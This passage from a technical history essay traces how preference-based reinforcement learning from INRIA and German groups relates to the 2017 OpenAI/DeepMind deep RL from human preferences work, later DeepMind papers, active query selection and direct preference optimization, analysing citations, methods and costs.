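Suppose one pair of clips shows two ways of falling over, and the three models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred. Another pair shows two good ways of running, and the predictions are 70%, 60% and 50%. The rule picks the pair of falls because the predictions for it vary more. The answer may help the reward model rank falls correctly, but improving a robot that already stays upright requires knowing which way of running is better.

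Christiano and colleagues describe their rule as "a crude approximation". They write that a program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer, but they leave this to future work.

Computation is a large part of the explanation. The 2014 INRIA algorithm could compute almost 100 new policies to find one question, but a whole training session on its small simulated tasks took less than a minute. Training one Atari agent takes about a day, so computing even one new policy from scratch for each of 5,500 questions would take about 15 years. Starting from the current policy and asking questions in batches would reduce this, but it would probably still take longer than checking where three networks disagree.

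Asking for fewer answers would also have saved little money. Computation for an Atari agent cost about $25, and the answers cost $36. Halving the number of answers would save $18, but a selection rule that doubled the computation would add $25. Christiano and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of answers further was already bringing diminishing returns. This makes sense when the answers come from contractors on the minimum wage, but much less when they come from a doctor, or from anyone who wants a machine to learn her own preferences and cannot share the work with strangers.

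### Akrour's assessment in 2024

In a talk in November 2024, Akrour argued for asking fewer questions. He said that deep methods still needed an unrealistic 500 or more answers, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that chose their questions actively. He was planning to use preferences in farming, to teach a program when a particular farmer wants to water and fertilize a crop, and he thought 500 answers would probably be too many. He also pointed out that dividing the questions among several contractors, as the 2017 team did, defeats the purpose of personalization.

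He listed three compromises in the 2017 method that allowed it to work with deep networks. The program takes its clips from what the policy has already done instead of generating behaviour worth asking about, so the clips may not be varied enough. An ensemble of three networks may be a poor measure of uncertainty. Disagreement among the networks also leads to too much exploration, because the robot does not need a reward model equally accurate everywhere.

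The numbers support him. In the 2017 survey, the better algorithms needed 5 to 40 preferences on standard problems, so 500 is between 12 and 100 times as many. But the tasks were very different. The 2014 learner balanced a pole after two answers, but it was given prepared features and a model of how the pole moves. The deep method had to learn which measurements or pixels mattered as well as what the person wanted.

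Christiano and colleagues included a pole-balancing task because it was typical of earlier research. They used 700 human comparisons for it, 350 times as many as the INRIA learner needed. That ratio is weak evidence of how efficient the methods are, because 700 was the budget the researchers set for all eight robot tasks, not the smallest number that worked. A fair test would give both methods the same description of the pole and count the answers each one needs. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from passive questions and how much from harder tasks.

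Akrour also described a 2024 result that complicates his argument. Hu and colleagues improved on earlier deep methods by drawing questions at random from the agent's most recent behaviour and training only one reward model, with no measure of uncertainty. Recent clips are relevant to the current policy, so restricting questions to them may matter more than choosing carefully among them. But Akrour wondered whether people would find such similar clips hard to rank. Ranking mistakes had slowed his own learner in 2014.

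### Whether active querying has returned

Some researchers kept working on active querying. In 2018, *APRIL: Interactively Learning to Summarise* reused the name of the INRIA algorithm for a program that first chooses which pairs of summaries to ask about and then trains a summarizer by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, described choosing questions by expected information gain as an important research challenge. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) released *APReL*, a software library for robotics that includes existing active querying methods. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Randomized Exploration Meets Experimental Design* (2025) still lists practical algorithms for choosing questions, and reducing the work of human evaluators, as open challenges.

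Recent work on control has returned to several of the earlier ideas. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips in which the robot moves in clearly different ways, so that people can compare them easily, and uses their answers to direct exploration towards situations they care about. It was tested on six simulated tasks and four on real robots. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent asks a group of human trainers for feedback after each run, but only on the steps about which it is most uncertain.

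The INRIA program of 2014 kept a probability distribution over all the weights of a linear score, which is impractical for the thousands of weights in a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead describes a program that trains a network on a few initial answers, records how its weights change, and finds a small number of directions that capture most of the change. It then keeps a distribution only over positions along those directions, updates it after each answer, and uses it to pick the next question from a pool.

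Picking a pair from a pool can be slow, since 1,000 clips make 499,500 possible pairs. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, instead construct the pair whose answer should be most informative. They tested this on tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot, among other tasks. Like the INRIA group, they assume that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical. They add that answers are unreliable when the options have almost nothing in common, which neither the INRIA noise model nor the Bradley-Terry model allows for.

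For language models, the evidence conflicts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that choosing which pairs of responses to label produced significantly better reward models and fine-tuned language models than fixed rules did. It lists an interface for human annotators as a future extension, which suggests that the labels in its experiments came from automatic judges. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a two-stage rule that first looks for responses about which the language model is uncertain, then considers the difference in their predicted rewards. As the title indicates, random selection was hard to beat when both approaches had the same budget.

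The two studies may be compatible, because they tested different situations. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the language model being trained writes the candidate responses itself, so even a random pair is relevant to its current behaviour, as in the work by Hu and colleagues. Selection can help more when the pool contains many irrelevant or nearly identical responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also recommends, as a high priority for future research, choosing which models should write the responses instead of only choosing among finished ones. That would be a step towards APRIL (2012), which searched for a new behaviour to show the evaluator.

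## How papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic cited this work

Christiano and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that earlier researchers had already considered learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimizing it. They described their key contribution as scaling this up to deep reinforcement learning. They also said which parts of their method resembled which earlier papers, so their citations are useful evidence of how much they took from the European groups.

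Some citations are better evidence of influence than others. Researchers may cite a paper only as a predecessor, which shows that they knew of it when they published. They may also say that they adopted its method, did something different, or have not yet tried one of its ideas. An adopted method is the best evidence of influence, although the researchers may have thought of it before they found the paper.

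### What the 2017 team credited to earlier papers

Christiano and colleagues cite two INRIA papers, *APRIL* (2012) and *Programming by Feedback* (2014), for the method as a whole, writing that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach". In all three papers, the program learns a score from comparisons, trains a policy to do well on that score, and then requests comparisons of new behaviour.

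For its short clips, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites an American group, Wilson and colleagues, who used comparisons of short segments in 2012. The paper describes its approach as closely following theirs and lists the differences, such as learning a reward instead of inferring a target policy.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard's late-1950s choice rule for the formula that turns rewards into the probability that a person prefers one option to another. This part of the method did not come from INRIA, where Akrour and colleagues had discussed Luce and Shepard's rule in 2014 but used their own threshold model. The Darmstadt group had used the Bradley-Terry formula in 2016 as one half of a mixture, but the 2017 paper cites that group's work only as a predecessor.

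"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes its rule for choosing questions as similar to one that Daniel and colleagues at Darmstadt published in 2014. The similarity is loose. Both methods use uncertainty in the reward estimate, but they measure it differently, and Daniel's asked for ratings instead of comparisons.

The 2017 team cites *APRIL* again as the source of an idea they had not tried, which was to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. Alongside it they cite a 2016 workshop paper by David Krueger, Jan Leike and others about an agent that is penalized each time it observes a reward. Leike was also an author of the 2017 paper, so the team could have reached this idea without *APRIL*. They do not cite Viappiani and Boutilier, from whom the INRIA group had taken its criterion for choosing questions.

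The other citations of the European papers only list them as earlier work. One list, on human ratings or rankings, includes the INRIA papers of 2011 and 2012, Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary survey of 2013, Daniel's 2015 paper and the model-free method of 2016. A second, on learning from preferences in general, contains Fürnkranz and colleagues' 2012 article and INRIA's 2014 paper, *Programming by Feedback*. It is odd that the 2012 INRIA paper is listed under human rankings and the 2014 one is not, because a program gave all the answers in the 2012 paper, while the 2014 paper included training on a real Nao robot.

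Eight of the 45 works in the reference list come from INRIA, Darmstadt and Marburg. The list omits Cheng and colleagues' 2011 paper on ranking actions and the Marburg group's racing algorithm. Both come from research that tried to avoid numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues assumed a hidden reward from the start, so they did not need that research.

### Whether they described the INRIA papers correctly

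After crediting the INRIA papers, Christiano and colleagues explain how their own work differs. They write that the earlier tasks were either small and discrete or continuous with four degrees of freedom, and that the reward was linear in the expectations of "hand-coded features". The two INRIA papers contain six tasks:

| Paper | Task | State | Description of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Car in the valley | 2 numbers | Time in automatically formed clusters |
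| 2012 | Cancer treatment | 2 numbers | Time in automatically formed clusters |
| 2014 | Pole on a cart | 2 numbers | Nine features chosen by the researchers |
| 2014 | Bicycle | 4 numbers | Not described in the main text |
| 2014 | Grid | 25 separate states | Time in each state |
| 2014 | Nao robot | 13 or 20 separate states | Not described in the main text |

The term "hand-coded" fits the pole task, because somebody had to choose the combinations of angle and speed on which its nine features are centred. The term is wrong for the 2012 paper, where the program formed the clusters itself. In the grid task, the description is just the list of states, which hardly counts as hand-coding.

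The contrast in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" would have been correct if the paper had called the features fixed. In both INRIA papers, the evaluator's answers only changed the weight of each feature. If two situations fell into the same cluster, the program could not learn to treat them differently, however many answers it received. In the 2017 method, the answers also change which patterns the neural network detects. This difference made the Atari results possible, so the mistake about the 2012 paper does not undermine the argument.

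The "four degrees of freedom" come from the bicycle task, whose state consists of two angles and their rates of change. An engineer would count only the two angles as degrees of freedom. The other continuous tasks had states of only two numbers, so the description makes the earlier work sound slightly more complex than it was.

More importantly, Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to the papers of 2012 and 2014, but mention the 2011 paper only in a list. Akrour and colleagues write that their 2012 algorithm differs from the 2011 one only in how the robot trains itself between demonstrations, so the approach was already complete in 2011. The 2011 maze robot also recorded ten numbers at each time step, so including that robot would have made the earlier tasks look less simple.

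### Two DeepMind papers from 2018

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations. The agent first imitated an expert's recorded games and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips. It beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone.

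"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) calls "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (2017) its "direct predecessor" and adopts its use of clips, its formula for preferences and its instructions to contractors. When it first mentions learning from trajectory preferences, it cites only Wilson's paper and the 2017 paper. European work makes up five of its 57 citations and appears later, in a list of research on human ratings and rankings.

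In their joint survey, the Darmstadt and INRIA researchers had proposed inferring a utility from demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons, which is close to what Ibarz and colleagues did eleven months later. Ibarz and colleagues cite the survey, but as an overview of the field. They took the imitation step from a deep learning method by Todd Hester and colleagues, and they give two problems with the 2017 method as reasons for combining demonstrations with comparisons. Random exploration gave people clips that were too similar, and comparisons conveyed only a few hundred bits per hour. The survey may have encouraged them, but these problems are enough to explain why they added demonstrations.

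Ibarz and colleagues also tried choosing clips on which their reward models disagreed, and found that this slowed training and was no better than choosing at random. They still write that a program should ideally use its uncertainty to choose clips, but they don't return to the INRIA group's idea of estimating how useful an answer would be. They cite *APRIL* only in a list of earlier research.

They also found that human answers could mislead the agent. Their annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the reward model turned these preferences into what they call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour. The earlier example of the car in the valley showed the same danger of treating prospects as rewards. As support for the view that people are bad at shaping rewards, they cite a 2017 paper by James MacGlashan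 and colleagues on human feedback about an agent's individual actions. On this question, the 2018 team cited American research on interactive training rather than the European groups.

The second paper is a research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). They propose learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it, so that capable systems do what their users intend. They list many ways a user can communicate an intention, including demonstrations, scores and corrections to actions. For preferences over trajectories, they cite four European works, including both INRIA papers that the 2017 team had credited with the basic approach. For the version with deep networks, they cite Christiano and colleagues and a 2018 paper on translation.

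Fürnkranz and colleagues' 2012 article is one of the four examples. The citation fits the article's formal framework, which compares trajectories, better than its algorithm, which ranks actions.

Leike and colleagues also rely on a premise that the INRIA group had used since 2011, that judging an outcome is often easier than producing the right behaviour. Akrour and colleagues justified it by the practical needs of swarm robotics, whereas Leike and colleagues use an analogy with computational complexity. In some mathematical problems, such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, checking a proposed solution is quick but finding one may take extremely long. Leike and colleagues also use the premise to suggest, as the INRIA papers do not, that people might be able to supervise work too complex for them to judge alone if one trained agent can help them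 evaluate the next.

The table shows what each laboratory paper uses the European works for.

| European work | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Leike and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, 2011 | Predecessor | Not cited | Not cited |
| INRIA, 2012 (*APRIL*) | Basic approach, contrast, idea not yet tried | Predecessor | Example of trajectory preferences |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Predecessor | Not cited | Example of trajectory preferences |
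| Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013 | Predecessor | Predecessor | Not cited |
| INRIA, 2014 (*Programming by Feedback*) | Basic approach, contrast | Not cited | Example of trajectory preferences |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Similar rule for choosing questions | Not cited | Not cited |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2015 | Predecessor | Predecessor | Not cited |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Predecessor | Predecessor | Not cited |
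| Joint survey, 2017 | Not yet published | Overview of the field | Example of trajectory preferences |

Direct citation continued in 2018, but the European papers had a smaller role. In 2017, the team used them to describe its algorithm and explain how it differed. Seventeen months later, Ibarz and colleagues could use the 2017 paper for that purpose, because it was closer to their own work in every technical respect. They could reasonably leave out the earlier history of each component, especially since they cited a survey that covers it.

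The three papers also do not give independent opinions about where the method came from, because Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote all three and Dario Amodei co-wrote two. Amodei and Tom Brown, who both co-wrote the 2017 paper, were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021, so part of the company's connection to this research is through its founders. Citations from 2017 and 2018 do not show whether later papers on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic cited the European work or only the 2017 paper.

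### Direct preference optimization and label ranking

In his 2024 talk, Akrour divides methods for learning from preferences into two kinds. The first kind learns a reward from preferences and then uses reinforcement learning, and he places his own 2014 algorithm and the 2017 method in this group. The second goes from preferences to a policy without a separate reward model. He places Fürnkranz and colleagues' 2012 algorithm in this group, along with direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023.

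Direct preference optimization starts from a common way of training language models on human judgements. A program first learns a score U(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. It then adjusts the language model π to get high scores while staying close to the original model π₀. A constant β sets how strongly it penalises departures, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best possible model under these conditions is

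π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(U(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equation can be solved for the score:

U(x, y) = β · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two scores. What remains depends only on the two language models:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [ln(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]))

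The program adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the formula gives the first an 80% chance of being preferred. With β at 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change about a million-fold to give the same 80%.

If we treat the prompt as a state and the whole answer as one action, this does resemble label ranking. In both cases, the data says which of two actions is better in a given state, and the model that learns to predict these preferences also chooses the action. But the two methods differ in most other respects:

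| | Policy iteration, 2012 | Direct preference optimization, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Trial runs after each action | Judgements of complete answers |
| Available actions | A short, fixed list | Any text |
| Learned model | One small model for each pair of actions | The language model itself |
| New preferences | In every round, using the current policy | Usually none, since the data is fixed |
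| Limit on change | None | Stays close to the original model |
| Hidden score | Not assumed | Assumed by the formula |

The 2012 label ranking method could not have handled language because it would need a separate small model for every pair of possible answers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word parts can produce 125 trillion answers that are only three units long. Direct preference optimization doesn't need these separate models because a language model already gives every answer a probability.

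A deeper difference is that Rafailov's method still uses numerical rewards, which Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to do without. It removes the separate reward model, but its second equation assigns a hidden score to every answer. Those scores cannot reproduce preferences that form a cycle. The small models of the 2012 algorithm can record such a cycle, although the policy still has to pick one action. Direct preference optimization therefore matches INRIA's approach on whether to use numerical scores, the question that most divided the European groups.

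Akrour's grouping also differs from the one in the 2017 survey, which he co-authored. The survey does not count the 2012 algorithm among those that learn a policy directly. Dividing methods by whether they use a reward model is a reasonable simplification for a talk, but the match depends on that one criterion.

A closer mathematical match is the policy update in Darmstadt's 2016 algorithm, which has the same form as the first equation above, with Q in place of U and η in place of β. Wirth and colleagues used it to obtain a policy from a learned utility, while Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the utility so that they would not have to learn one separately. This similarity is not evidence of borrowing either, because the same expression appears whenever someone maximizes a score while penalising or limiting divergence from an earlier policy. Akrour's slide sorts the methods by what they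 learn, not by who influenced whom. The derivation of direct preference optimization starts from an objective that language model researchers were already using, so label ranking is not needed to explain it.

### Descent or rediscovery

By one account, the laboratories continued the European work with larger models. Zhang et al. wrote in 2019 that Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. had extended earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning. Akrour describes the 2017 method of Christiano et al. as one of the first deep versions of preference-based reinforcement learning. The 2025 survey by Kaufmann et al. also describes RLHF as building on the older field.

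Two of these accounts come from researchers in the field that the accounts describe as the ancestor. Akrour developed the INRIA algorithms, and Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, led part of the German work. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas are less closely connected to that field, but they cite the 2017 survey and sort the earlier methods into the same three groups, so that survey probably influenced their view of how the research fits together.

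The 2017 team wrote that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier papers. This is better evidence, because the statement makes the algorithm look less original, and the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of earlier work. The team also compared the number of answers, the human time and the complexity of the tasks with INRIA's, which suggests that it regarded INRIA's work as the standard to improve on.

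The other account is that the laboratory researchers arrived at the same idea for their own reasons and had the computing power to make it work. Their reasons were certainly different. Christiano and colleagues begin with concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values, and cite Amodei's 2016 paper on AI safety as well as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. Leike and colleagues connect their agenda to the same 2016 paper, which had raised the problem of training an agent when human feedback is scarce. Someone who started with that problem could easily think of learning a reward model from a person's answers to occasional questions.

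The team also did not need the INRIA papers for the components. Wilson's group had already compared short segments, and the formula for the answers was more than 60 years old. TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, had learned a model of a person's feedback, although from positive and negative signals instead of comparisons. The reinforcement learning algorithms came from the deep learning community. The mistake about hand-coded features also suggests that the team did not work closely from the 2012 algorithm, but this is weak evidence, since it is easy to make a mistake in a short summary of two papers.

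Akrour and colleagues at INRIA wrote in 2014 that, to their knowledge, Eric Brochu and colleagues had been the first to study this kind of interaction, in 2007. Brochu's program helped people find the right settings for a computer-generated image. It showed a new image, asked the user how it compared with earlier ones, learned a utility function from the answers and used it to choose the next image. Akrour and colleagues named this work as an inspiration for *APRIL*, and Christiano and colleagues cite a later paper by Brochu on animation. This shared source would explain some of the resemblance between the two groups' work even if neither had read the other's.

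In the 2017 paper's acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts. Both had co-written a 2016 paper on learning a reward from scores that people give to trajectories, so they knew research close to INRIA's and may have told the team about it. But people who read drafts often suggest references after the work is finished, so the acknowledgement fits either account.

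The laboratories knew when they published that the method had a history, and they said so, so they did not publish it believing it was new. Their citations do not establish that the 2017 team began with INRIA's algorithm and replaced its parts one by one, because a reference list does not record when the team read each paper. The safest conclusion is that the team openly placed its work in an existing line of research, took the general procedure as known, and built most of the components from other sources. Deciding whether the INRIA papers gave the team the idea would require dated drafts or the team's recollections of how the project began.
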